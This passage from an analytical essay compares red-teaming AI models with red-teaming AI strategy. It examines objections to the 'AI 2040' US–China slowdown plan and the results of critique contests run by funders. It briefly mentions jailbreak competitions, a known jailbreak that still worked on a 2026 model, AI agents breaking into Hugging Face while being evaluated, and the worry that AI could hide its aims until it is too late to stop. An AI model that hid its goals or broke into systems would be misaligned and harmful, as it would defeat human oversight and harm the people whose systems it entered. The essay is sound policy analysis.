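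With only eight forecasters, that figure is rough. It also measures how far an answer would move a belief, while a planner needs to know something slightly different, which is whether the answer would change the choice. If the alternative has a 25% chance of success, news that lowers the plan's chance from 30% to 26% doesn't change the choice, but news that lowers it from 26% to 24% does, even though it moves the belief only half as far.

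The institute also tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people with opposite views. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, including outcomes short of extinction, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

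So an investigation probably won't settle the deepest objections to an AI strategy in time to help. For those, the planner would do better to look for changes that would help whether or not the objections are right.

### Why objections cost less to make than to answer

A critic only needs to describe one way a plan could fail. To answer, the planner has to show that the failure can't happen or that the plan would work anyway, and often has to explain part of the plan again to people who haven't read it.

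The planner's answers also have to be consistent with each other. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recalls that while writing *AI 2040* its members often had ideas they liked that contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between them. Critics don't have to agree with each other, so one can object that a plan is too slow and another that it's too fast. The planner has to answer both, although they can't both be right.

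Critics of a strategy also risk very little by raising a wrong objection, since nobody can reject a claim about 2035 the way a judge rejects a failed attack on a model. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter wrote that the plan did nothing to slow research into better algorithms. One of the planners replied that this was overstated and quoted passages to the contrary. The commenter then admitted to only skimming the scenario and said that replying quickly had a rhetorical advantage.

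If each answer takes five hours, a planner with 100 hours can answer 20 objections. It makes sense to start with the objections whose answers are most useful per hour, rather than those people repeat most often. But red-teaming is also practical because objecting is easy, since finding one real flaw takes much less work than proving that a plan has none.

### Five questions for a quick judgement

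A planner usually can't estimate the value of information for every objection, but can ask five questions that approximate it.

An objection that names a step of the plan that would fail, such as "the licensing office can't inspect second-hand chips", gives the planner something to check or fix, unlike a general complaint such as "governments never keep their word". But a critic who doesn't name a step may still be correct that too many things have to go right. If ten steps must all succeed and each has an independent 90% chance, the plan has about a 35% chance. Even a precise objection to a step isn't decisive if the plan doesn't need that step.

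One way to identify weak objections, such as "coordination is hard", is to ask whether they would sink every plan. Planners can misuse this test by forgetting that their options include doing nothing or doing something modest. An objection may also apply to every plan but be a much bigger problem for some than others. For example, difficulty in coordinating threatens a treaty among 50 countries more than a law passed by one.

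A planner can also ask whether the critic is comparing the plan with a real alternative. A detailed plan often looks worse than an unwritten one because readers can see only the detailed plan's flaws. But an engineer can know that a bridge will fall without knowing how to design a better one. The planner needs an alternative before choosing, but shouldn't ignore a warning because the critic didn't supply one.

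If the flaw is fixable, the planner should usually revise the plan rather than abandon it. Planners probably overestimate their chances of rescuing a plan this way, since each repair adds something else that has to work. If three repairs each have an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 51%.

One test of an objection is whether it still stands after the plan's defenders have replied. A reply can show that the critic misread the plan. But a wrong reply can also win the argument, as Robert McNamara's did against George Ball, because the defenders usually know the plan best and choose which points to answer. It helps to ask someone outside the dispute to write down what remains of the objection after the reply.

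### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their AI chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and everyone pauses new training. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Progress must be slow enough for people to be confident that it's safe, companies must publish almost all their AI research, many companies and countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders, and progress must be reversible. To make it reversible, the rivals can destroy the data centres built during the deal if it breaks down. They might use remote kill switches, or put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese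 ones in Canada. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, the countries pause again, and in 2040 they begin moving carefully to superintelligence.

The project also sketched what else the United States might do. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide written with the help of AI, summarises how the planners compared the options. The estimated chances of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong aims are Eli Lifland's, and the odds of each plan happening span the estimates of five of the six planners.

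| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

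The comparison leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt to more capable AI, although the planners say it might be better than Plan A. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D.

Friedman also reports the 3–15% range, along with the project's estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant annual rate, that is about 6% a year, and the cumulative risk would be just over half by 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in late July, gives slightly higher odds of 5–20% that Plan A or something like it happens. He also estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Lawfare notes that he had already revised his estimate of whether policymakers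 would adopt the plan. The planners thus expect that their plan probably won't happen and would be dangerous if it did.

### "It will never happen"

The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collected ten common objections, including that America would never agree to the plan and that China would never agree. On their own, these two don't settle whether to campaign for the plan, because the planners already think adoption is unlikely. The choice depends on what else campaigners could do with the same effort.

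A critic could use Lifland's estimates to make this objection decisive. Suppose a campaign can shift some probability from Plan D, the race, to another plan. Each percentage point shifted to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47 points, and each point shifted to Plan C+ raises it by 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 points. Campaigners should therefore prefer Plan A unless the same effort would shift more than 2.35 times as much probability to C+. A critic who gave good reasons to think domestic regulation is three times as easy to win would have a strong case for changing the campaign.

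Nobody knows that ratio. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but can't predict what will be possible after AI has changed things. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, compares the deal with nuclear arms control and finds the arguments against it no stronger than the arguments against a nuclear deal were in the late 1940s. The comparison offers limited comfort, since the first limits on Soviet and American missiles came only in 1972.

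Friedman more specifically doubts that any terms would suit both Beijing and Washington. Some critics Zvi quotes share this doubt because they expect China to insist on equality in AI and the United States to insist on staying ahead. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* gives the United States 35% of the world's AI chips and robots and China 20%. Zvi accepts that finding terms would be difficult, but answers that many agreements looked impossible until governments needed them badly enough.

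Friedman also objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The project's tabletop exercises don't resolve this objection. The project has run about ten with Plan A, and they ended much better on average than its other games. But it told players at the start that the United States and China already wanted a deal, so these exercises can show how a deal might fail later but not whether anyone would make one.

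### Regulating at home first

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, helped the project improve *AI 2040* and then published his remaining objections. According to Zvi, Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and thinks readers can't tell which events the planners want and which they included for realism. He suggested removing the dates and would prefer humans to hand over control to AI more slowly. Zvi writes that the planners would also prefer a slower handover, so this part of the dispute is mostly about presentation. The project wrote a supplement to separate its hopes from its predictions, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the project wishes it had done this better. Clearer labels would help readers but wouldn't change which plan to choose.

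Ngo also argued that the scenario puts too much weight on a race between the United States and China and too little on politics inside each country. He thought a deal would be more robust if it built on domestic regulation. This objection passes the quick tests well. It applies to a specific step, the international deal that begins the scenario. It wouldn't rule out every plan, and it comes with a possible fix.

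Kokotajlo now agrees about the order. He told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to match it, and credited feedback from several people. He thinks China would take the proposal more seriously if America had already made a sacrifice. Regulating first would let China catch up slightly. He also puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, so negotiators who start in 2029 may be too late.

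According to Hamamoto, the project published tentative proposals in August 2026, including a rule that companies reserve perhaps 70% of their computing power for outside customers. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that cutting the share of computing power used for AI research from about half to around 10% would slow the race significantly.

The repair also weakens the objection that China will never agree. If the United States regulated first and then failed to get a deal, it would be roughly in Plan C+, where Lifland gives a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover. If it waited for a deal and failed, it might still be racing, where Lifland gives a 25% chance. So a planner can make this change without knowing what China will do.

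### What a broken deal leaves behind

"The deal will collapse" is not a decisive objection to Plan A, because it also counts against Plan S, the full pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the project's two main reasons for preferring Plan A to a full pause: a pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and secret projects would have longer to overtake everyone else. By Hamamoto's account, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, illustrates the risk of collapse with arms control. Russia and the United States kept nuclear limits for decades before the last treaty expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

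The choice between A and S therefore depends partly on what the world would be like after a collapse. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", because countries would build enormous numbers of chips but mostly not use them to find better ways of training AI. If the deal broke down, companies could immediately start using them for that. Kokotajlo accepts this danger, and told 80,000 Hours that a race after a collapse might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. In the project's view, Plan S would leave behind fewer chips but also less progress on making AI safe.

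The planners offer two answers. One is to destroy the chips if the deal fails, as the reversibility principle requires. The other, described in *Additional research for Plan A*, is to limit computing power instead of algorithms, which would leave fewer chips available if the deal fails and be easier to enforce. But the project chose to expand computing power partly because secret projects can steal algorithms more easily than they can obtain chips. With fewer chips in the open, a secret project would be less far behind. In about two of the project's games, players limited computing power without making research transparent, made little progress on safety, and then lost control when a new American government removed the limits. Those games don't show whether the variant would work with transparency.

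The answer that relies on destroying chips faces a separate objection. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn notes that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring chips and punishing cheating, but none for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to learn on the job, regulators disagree about whether it's dangerous, and the two presidents argue until they agree to ban it. 1a3orn doubts that either country would let the other destroy much of its economy unless they had first agreed on how to settle disputes. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the warning here would depend on a panel of experts agreeing that a line of research had become dangerous, and experts often disagree.

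The AI Futures Project replied that its loose arrangement would still be better than the present one, and invited 1a3orn to propose something better. That is a good answer if the choice is between Plan A and racing, but it doesn't address 1a3orn's point that governments may refuse to sign a deal without such rules, which would lower the odds of adoption. 1a3orn's objection also matters to Davidson's, because the chips would still be there if governments couldn't agree that the moment had come to destroy them, or feared a false alarm. Designers could try to fix this now by writing a dispute procedure and testing it with people playing both governments.

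Kokotajlo has said he would probably favour something more like Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep a stable deal for decades. He would want something faster if he became convinced that a ten-year slowdown required simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party. Critics therefore know which evidence could change his mind, although they can't wait decades to see how long a deal on AI lasts.

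### A breakthrough that needs few chips

The commenter who had skimmed the scenario also raised a more serious objection under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Plan A mostly controls large data centres and requires companies to publish their research, which someone might use to find an algorithm so efficient that a small group could build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The commenter wants governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish or tell each other, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research.

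One of the planners replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Someone else pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of the algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. The commenter agreed that this would be very bad and still thought extinction within three years was 95% likely, so by that estimate the proposed fix would do little more than delay it.

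Others doubted that such a breakthrough is likely. One reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power have been rare, and that critics would need to explain why Plan A would make them more common. An explanation would help separate this objection from a general fear about AI, since the same breakthrough could also ruin Plans B, C and D. Critics could answer that more people would read the published research and have more chips for small experiments. The planners could reply that the deal slows research into algorithms.

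Whether the objection is decisive depends on the annual chance of such a breakthrough, which nobody knows. If it's 1%, the chance over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 is about 10%, which is probably too low to outweigh the other reasons for Plan A. If it's 10%, the chance over the same period is about 69%, and a planner should seriously consider Plan S, which bans research into better algorithms. Past breakthroughs are only a rough guide to the annual chance, because AI systems may do much of the research in the 2030s.

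### Power and privacy

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A and prefers trial and error to planning in advance. His main political objection is that the plan would give governments tools of repression. He cites the devices that would monitor data centres, and says the system is designed to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it.

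*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disputes several of his descriptions. Krier wrote that the plan would in effect nationalise the AI industry, and the project replied that it proposes no such thing. He also treated a remark about the lack of a worldwide regulator as a complaint, whereas the project says it was describing a constraint on its plan. On repression, the project argued that the American government can already see inside data centres, and that monitoring would let the public and other countries see too. This answers the claim that Plan A creates a new power in the United States, but it is less help in judging whether a government would use the power more often once the equipment was everywhere. Krier also asked whether China would really let its public see what its regulators were doing, and the reply restated why China would want a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that complete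 transparency about research is probably the least likely of the plan's main elements to happen.

1a3orn put figures on the privacy objection. Under the plan, the world could use the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run consumer AI with a guarantee that companies keep no record of what users ask, and 100 billion, a million times as many, to run it without that guarantee. If people do nearly all their work through AI, governments could read nearly all of it. The AI Futures Project conceded that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on publishing the most advanced models for anyone to run. It also asked whether there would be any less surveillance under Plans B, C or D.

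So the planners could fix this now by raising the private share. But 1a3orn's deeper objection is that the deal gives each country a reason to catch the other cheating on chips, and gives neither a reason to protect its own citizens' privacy, so governments could quietly drop the privacy rules and keep the rest. A commenter extended this to any plan, since the governments carrying it out could switch to a version that gives them more power. This objection would count against every plan except perhaps Plan S, so it's a poor reason to choose racing over Plan A. It's a better reason to reject both, or to insist that countries write privacy into the part of the deal that they check.

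1a3orn and the project came closest to agreeing on China's motives. 1a3orn doubted that China would expect to fall far behind, since it leads the world in industries from batteries to industrial robots and trails the United States in AI by perhaps eight months. The project conceded that if China caught up, its argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker, but said the United States would then have more reason to want one. 1a3orn accepted this. The reply shifted the question from whether China would want a deal to whether the United States would, and left open whether both would want one at the same time.

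### Whether superintelligence is coming

Zvi thinks the loudest objection, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. If so, Plan A would impose enormous burdens to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, and Zvi agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Ngo's doubts about a sudden leap in AI's abilities support the same objection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this disagreement explains much of the rest of the dispute. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain an ordinary technology, and would be closer to the planners if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, but he is very unsure which is true.

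Zvi also thinks it's a good sign that some objections come from opposite directions, such as that the plan is too fast and that it's too slow. This is weak evidence, because one side can still be completely right. Buterin's two worlds need different plans, and there is no reason to think a compromise would suit either.

Buterin suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would show the danger is real, such as unemployment above 25% or a far worse pandemic, and agree to become more willing to slow down if enough of them happen. People who expect none of these events would give up little by agreeing. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make the promise and why anyone would keep it, since people have already ignored many events that they once called warning signs. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped after 29 months, supports this doubt. Kokotajlo also thinks AI could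 conceal its real aims until people can no longer stop it, in which case the events might come too late.

In the meantime, Buterin favours work that would be useful in either world, such as more secure software and hardware and better defences against pandemics. Zvi supports that work, but doesn't think it would be enough if superintelligence arrived.

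## How to divide effort between the two practices

Red-teaming makes models more robust and plans better, which is worth paying for whether or not superintelligence is coming. But a funder with a limited budget still has to decide how to split it between attacking models and attacking plans.

### What the money has bought

Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in prizes for its 2025 competition with AISI. Entrants broke the models 62,000 times, so each success cost less than $3 in prizes. A developer learns little from the hundredth success of the same kind, so the cost for each pair of one model and one kind of misbehaviour is a more useful measure. With 22 models and 44 kinds of misbehaviour, there were 968 pairs, and the prizes came to about $177 for each. The AI companies that co-sponsored the competition received the full set of attacks, which they can use to test later models.

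The prize money does not include the cost of staff, computing or AISI's reviews of appeals. Only 161 of the thousands of entrants won anything, so most worked unpaid.

Companies also offer bounties, which cost them little if nobody succeeds. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions about biological and chemical dangers. An unclaimed bounty is some evidence that the flaw is hard to find, but it may only mean that few skilled people tried.

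Funders of strategy critiques have offered similar sums. In September 2022, GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities by estimating how much good each does per dollar, announced its Change Our Mind contest for critiques of those estimates. It received 49 entries and paid two prizes of $20,000, eight of $5,000 and 39 of $500. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier criticism had inspired the contest, bringing the total to $119,500.

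One GiveWell researcher read every contest entry and listed 100 suggestions to follow up. GiveWell expected one winning entry, on water chlorination, to change its estimate for that programme by 5% to 10%. It didn't expect to add or drop any charity because of the contest. Some entrants proposed changes very close to what GiveWell was already doing, because its spreadsheets were hard to follow.

The criticism that inspired the contest probably mattered more. GiveWell had assumed that the income gains from treating people for parasitic worms last 40 years without fading. Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* (2022) explains that in the main study the gains shrank by about 12% a year, which cuts the total economic benefit by 60%. GiveWell's best guess was that the correction lowered the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%. With the correction, it would have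 sent $2 million to $8 million less to deworming, out of $55 million since late 2019.

GiveWell deliberately kept the contest narrow. Isabel Arjmand, its special projects officer, explained that staff could evaluate critiques of existing estimates fairly easily, and that such critiques could still influence that year's grants. A proposal to choose charities in an entirely different way probably couldn't influence them, because little time remained.

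In 2023 GiveWell red-teamed its own work. According to GiveWell, its researchers and outside experts spent two weeks on each of its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that, out of about $340 million in grants for 2024, the red-teaming led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants that it otherwise wouldn't have made and to hold back about $20 million that it otherwise would have granted.

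Most of that change came from one correction. GiveWell had relied on a single source for how many people die of each disease. When it compared several sources, it concluded that it had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and it directed over $29 million to malaria programmes there. GiveWell also cut its estimate for bed nets by 20% to 25% after finding that more children than it had assumed would get nets without its campaigns, but this didn't change any grant.

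The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much larger prizes in September 2022. Beckstead, who ran the fund, published the probabilities behind its spending on AI. If human-level AI arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. Anyone whose analysis moved that figure to 7% or to 35% would win $500,000, and anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund made similar offers about when human-level AI would arrive.

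FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that it now seemed very unlikely that entrants would receive any prizes. So nobody learned whether such large prizes could change a funder's mind. Entrants who had already done the work learned that critics also have to consider whether the judge will be able to pay.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It asked for essays on when human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts involved. The contest received 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). When a reader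 asked how the winners had changed the funder's views, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the entries as moving the judges' views "a ton".

### When the judge is the party criticised

A critique can improve a plan only if it convinces the planner. Both AI contests offered money for changing the organisers' minds, and the organisers decided whether their minds had changed. Beckstead's reason was that the Future Fund's own probabilities determined how it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so those were the ones it wanted to correct.

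But the planner may resist a correct critique. Beckstead conceded that entrants could doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit the spending was a mistake. He therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entry one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

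An outside panel guards against a planner's stubbornness, but its members may also find a false argument convincing. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chances at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, so they would probably have found an essay defending that view convincing.

The choice of judges also affects who wins. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. Open Philanthropy kept its panel anonymous so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's beliefs. The judges' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%, so an argument that changed one judge's mind might have been familiar to another.

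Contests like these also tend to attract arguments from one side. One of Open Philanthropy's two first prizes went to an essay arguing from interest rates that markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Zvi had already published a rebuttal but hadn't thought to enter it, which he regretted when the essay won. Other readers defended the essay, pointing out that investors lose money if they are wrong. The judges could have weighed this dispute more easily if they had received entries from both sides.

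Schukraft explained that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy because the contest had asked for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. Judges who read only the best challenges will see good arguments against their position whether or not it's right. Someone whose estimate is 15% shouldn't expect a contest to lower it on average, because anyone who expected that should lower the estimate immediately. If a funder becomes more sceptical after every such contest, it probably isn't correcting for how it chose the arguments.

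### Working out the return

A funder can compare the two practices by estimating four numbers for each: the chance *p* that the red team finds a real, decisive flaw, the chance *h* that the people responsible heed the finding, the gain *G* if they do, and the cost *C*. The expected return is

*phG* − *C*,

and the work breaks even when *p* = *C*/(*hG*).

Suppose a foundation plans to spend $50 million campaigning for a treaty, and a thorough critique would cost $100,000. If the critics find a decisive flaw and the foundation listens, it can redirect the money to do $10 million more good. If there's a 50% chance that it would listen, the critique breaks even when the probability of finding such a flaw is *p* = 100,000 / (0.5 × 10,000,000), or 2%. At 5%, the expected gain is $250,000, or $150,000 after paying for the critique.

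This leaves out the harm a persuasive but wrong critique can do. Suppose there's also a 10% chance that the critics raise a false objection that seems decisive, a 20% chance that the foundation acts on it, and a loss of $10 million if it does. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $200,000, which reduces the net return from $150,000 to −$50,000. It may therefore be worth paying someone to check the critics' objections.

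A red team's chance of finding a flaw in a model is close to 100%, but the gain from finding it is much harder to estimate. If a contest's total cost is $1 million and the developer acts on the results 80% of the time, the gain from acting on them has to be at least $1.25 million to cover the cost. Stopping one theft of customer records might be worth more than that, but finding that a model will write in French when its instructions forbid it is worth very little. A repair also has to prevent harm that the developer wouldn't have prevented anyway.

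GiveWell's 2023 exercise gives a rough idea of what a strategy critique can return under good conditions. If five people worked full time for the eight weeks, that was 1,600 hours, or $160,000 at $100 an hour. To cover this cost, the $37 million in new grants would need to do only about 0.4% more good than the money would have done otherwise. The follow-up work was probably much more expensive, but even at ten times the cost the figure would be 4.3%. GiveWell makes similar grants every year and could check its malaria figures against other people's, which someone criticising an AI treaty can't do.

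The formula should use the value of the next dollar, not the average value of the dollars already spent. If each reviewer independently finds 29% of a plan's flaws, as Schroter's reviewers did at first, the second adds about 21% of the total, but the tenth adds only 0.29 × 0.71⁹, or about 1.3%. A funder with ten reviewers will therefore usually do better by assigning a few to each of several plans than by assigning all ten to one.

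Model red-teaming also has diminishing returns. The top five entrants in the 2025 competition each succeeded on 924 of the 968 possible pairs, so they had probably run out of targets. Another skilled attacker would have added little to that contest but might have found something new in an untested model.

### The case for attacking models

An advantage of red-teaming models is that skill and results accumulate. Attackers get enough quick feedback to improve, and organisers can identify and hire the good ones. Gray Swan offered its top ten attackers fast-tracked job interviews with itself and AISI. Developers can rerun old attacks on every new model, so one found in 2025 may still be useful in 2026. Gray Swan also argues that public contests provide information that companies often miss when they test their own models.

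Funders of model red-teaming can also find out quickly when their money is being wasted. If a contest turns up only trivial failures, the organisers can rewrite its rules before the next one. A foundation that has funded strategy critiques for ten years may still not know whether the critics were any good.

But collecting more attacks doesn't mean that developers will fix the flaws behind them. The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 was already public, so the developer didn't need another contest to discover it. In that case, pressure to fix known flaws would have done more good than another prize.

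Companies also have commercial reasons to test their own products. If a foundation gives $1 million for model testing and a company cuts its testing budget by $800,000 in response, the foundation has bought only $200,000 of extra testing. GiveWell worries about the same effect among its fellow funders and commissioned a $197,000 outside review of it. Foundations can partly avoid the problem by paying for tests that companies would rather not run, such as audits for hidden loyalties to the company.

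Testing can also cause harm, which should count in deciding how much testing to do. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time.

Red-teaming a model would not reveal that a company or government was pursuing the wrong aim. A developer could fix every flaw that attackers found in its model and then use the model in a race the developer should never have entered.

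### The case for attacking plans

Even a small chance of correcting a plan can justify paying for a critique, because one plan can direct a great deal of money and many careers. Beckstead made a similar case when he announced the Future Fund's prizes. He thought the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that others hadn't scrutinised enough, and that a better answer might save it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

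Strategy critiques also take little time compared with the work they examine. GiveWell's research team works more than 70,000 hours a year, and the 1,600 hours assumed above would be about 2% of that.

Supporters of strategy red-teaming can reasonably argue that if they don't look for a strategy's errors, nobody will. Other people will eventually find many of a model's flaws, because users run into them and criminals look for them. But nobody earns money by finding flaws in a treaty proposal before governments adopt it, and if the treaty is meant to prevent extinction, people may not get to correct it after it fails.

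But AI strategy has plenty of critics. *AI 2040* attracted dozens of objections within weeks, and the 2023 essay contest drew 135 entries. Organisations find it much harder to work out which objections are right. One entrant in ControlAI's sprint, for example, received a single sentence of feedback from the reviewer.

AI makes this shortage worse by producing objections with almost no human effort. From May to September 2025, GiveWell had AI models criticise its research in six areas. In each area, someone spent about 15 minutes setting up the task and grantmakers spent about an hour reading the results. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) estimates that about 85% of the objections were misunderstandings or wouldn't have affected its conclusions. GiveWell had the impression that the useful share had doubled to about 30% by December, as the models improved.

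The researchers picked out 17 issues worth pursuing, six of them new to GiveWell. One was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and that none of the trials ran during a severe flood year. Another objection cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place, but its main point, that free chlorine might make local officials less keen to build piped water systems, was still reasonable. GiveWell found the method most useful in areas it had studied least, and doesn't expect it to lead to major changes in its grants.

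A planner could get a first set of objections the same way with little more than an hour's work. Most of the budget for strategy red-teaming could then go to having experts check the objections and to revising the plan.

### Buying an earlier verdict

A funder can also pay to get verdicts sooner. Before they start, planners could write down what the plan depends on, how likely each assumption is to be true, and what they will change if one turns out to be false. They can also list events that should happen by a certain date if the plan is working. Finally, they can run pilots. For example, the United States and China could each let the other inspect one data centre for six months before agreeing on anything larger.

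GiveWell similarly predicted that fixing the problems its red-teaming found would lead to $5 million to $40 million in new 2024 grants and cut $5 million to $40 million from grants it would otherwise have made. Its later estimates, $37 million and $20 million, both fell within those ranges. The ranges were wide and GiveWell graded itself, but it committed to figures it could later compare with results.

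Suppose that registered assumptions and a pilot would raise the chance of finding a decisive flaw in the $50 million campaign from 5% to 10%, and the chance that the foundation listens from 50% to 80%. Hard evidence from a pilot would probably persuade the planners more than an essay could. The expected gain would rise from $250,000 to 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $800,000, so the foundation should be willing to pay up to $550,000 for the registered assumptions and the pilot.

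Open Philanthropy has spent much more on this kind of work than on essays. It recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, 28 times the prize money in its 2023 essay contest. It also gave the institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

Getting a verdict sooner can still cost more than it is worth. GiveWell spent $900,000 on outside surveys of water programmes and $1.5 million on a study of how people use bed nets, but it decided against new surveys of vitamin A deficiency because they would have cost too much compared with the grants they might have affected.

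Pilots can also test the wrong thing. A country might welcome inspectors to one ordinary data centre but refuse them when its leading laboratory is close to superintelligence. Pilots are most useful for finding problems that should show up on a small scale, such as false alarms or disputes over access. They tell us much less about whether governments will keep their promises when the stakes are highest.

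### Plans that proceed by trial and error

Séb Krier thinks planners shouldn't depend on critics to foresee everything. He argues that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, while a step-by-step plan for something as broad as AI and the economy stacks up disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet". He would let societies keep muddling through, except with a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his argument that if developers had paused at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, the world would be far worse off, because people learned about AI systems by building them.

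The AI Futures Project agrees that pausing early would have taught people less, so its proposal, Plan A, would pause only once AI reaches roughly the most capable level that people can control. It also says that Plan A gives countries about ten more years to try different ways of making AI safe, whereas companies in a race would have a few months at most. It compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings in 1944. The landings soon departed from those plans but would have been hopeless without them.

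One reader replied that forcing companies to publish their research is a very large change to make at the start, so Krier could fairly say that the plan settles too much in advance. One of the planners told another reader that Plan A could also work with looser transparency rules, which makes it more flexible than the published scenario suggests.

The AI Futures Project also defends detail for its own sake, because it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a floor against which people can compare other proposals. If a politician proposes a ban on data centres, for example, people can ask where the politician expects it to lead and whether that is as good as Plan A. A detailed plan is also easier to criticise than a general intention to adapt. The objections about chip stockpiles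 and dispute procedures were possible only because the planners had been specific.

Trial and error works well when mistakes become visible quickly and people can recover from them. Suppose society runs 20 experiments with powerful AI and each has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If every mistake is reversible, the same 20 experiments are a good way to learn. Krier accepts that biosecurity needs precaution, so his dispute with the planners is largely about whether advanced AI does too.

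A planner who isn't sure can look for measures that help in several possible futures. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, identifies twenty policy options for Europe after considering five futures, including one where AI progress slows, one where AI systems automate their own improvement and one where countries cooperate. CFG wants governments to avoid betting heavily on one future. The approach gives less guidance when the futures call for opposite policies, such as slowing AI down and speeding it up.

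The choice between these approaches affects how a funder should divide the budget. A government that proceeds by trial and error depends on accurate reports of how its AI systems behave, so it needs a lot of model red-teaming. It needs strategy critics mainly to ask, before each step, whether it could undo the step. A government that commits to a detailed plan for 14 years needs more strategy critics at the start, because a wrong assumption might go unnoticed until late in the plan.

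### Why money follows what people can count

The organiser of a model competition can report how many attacks succeeded and how the models ranked, but a strategy critic who persuades a government not to sign a bad treaty has nothing similar to report. Grant officers who have to justify their spending each year will therefore find it easier to renew the competition's funding, even if the critic did more good.

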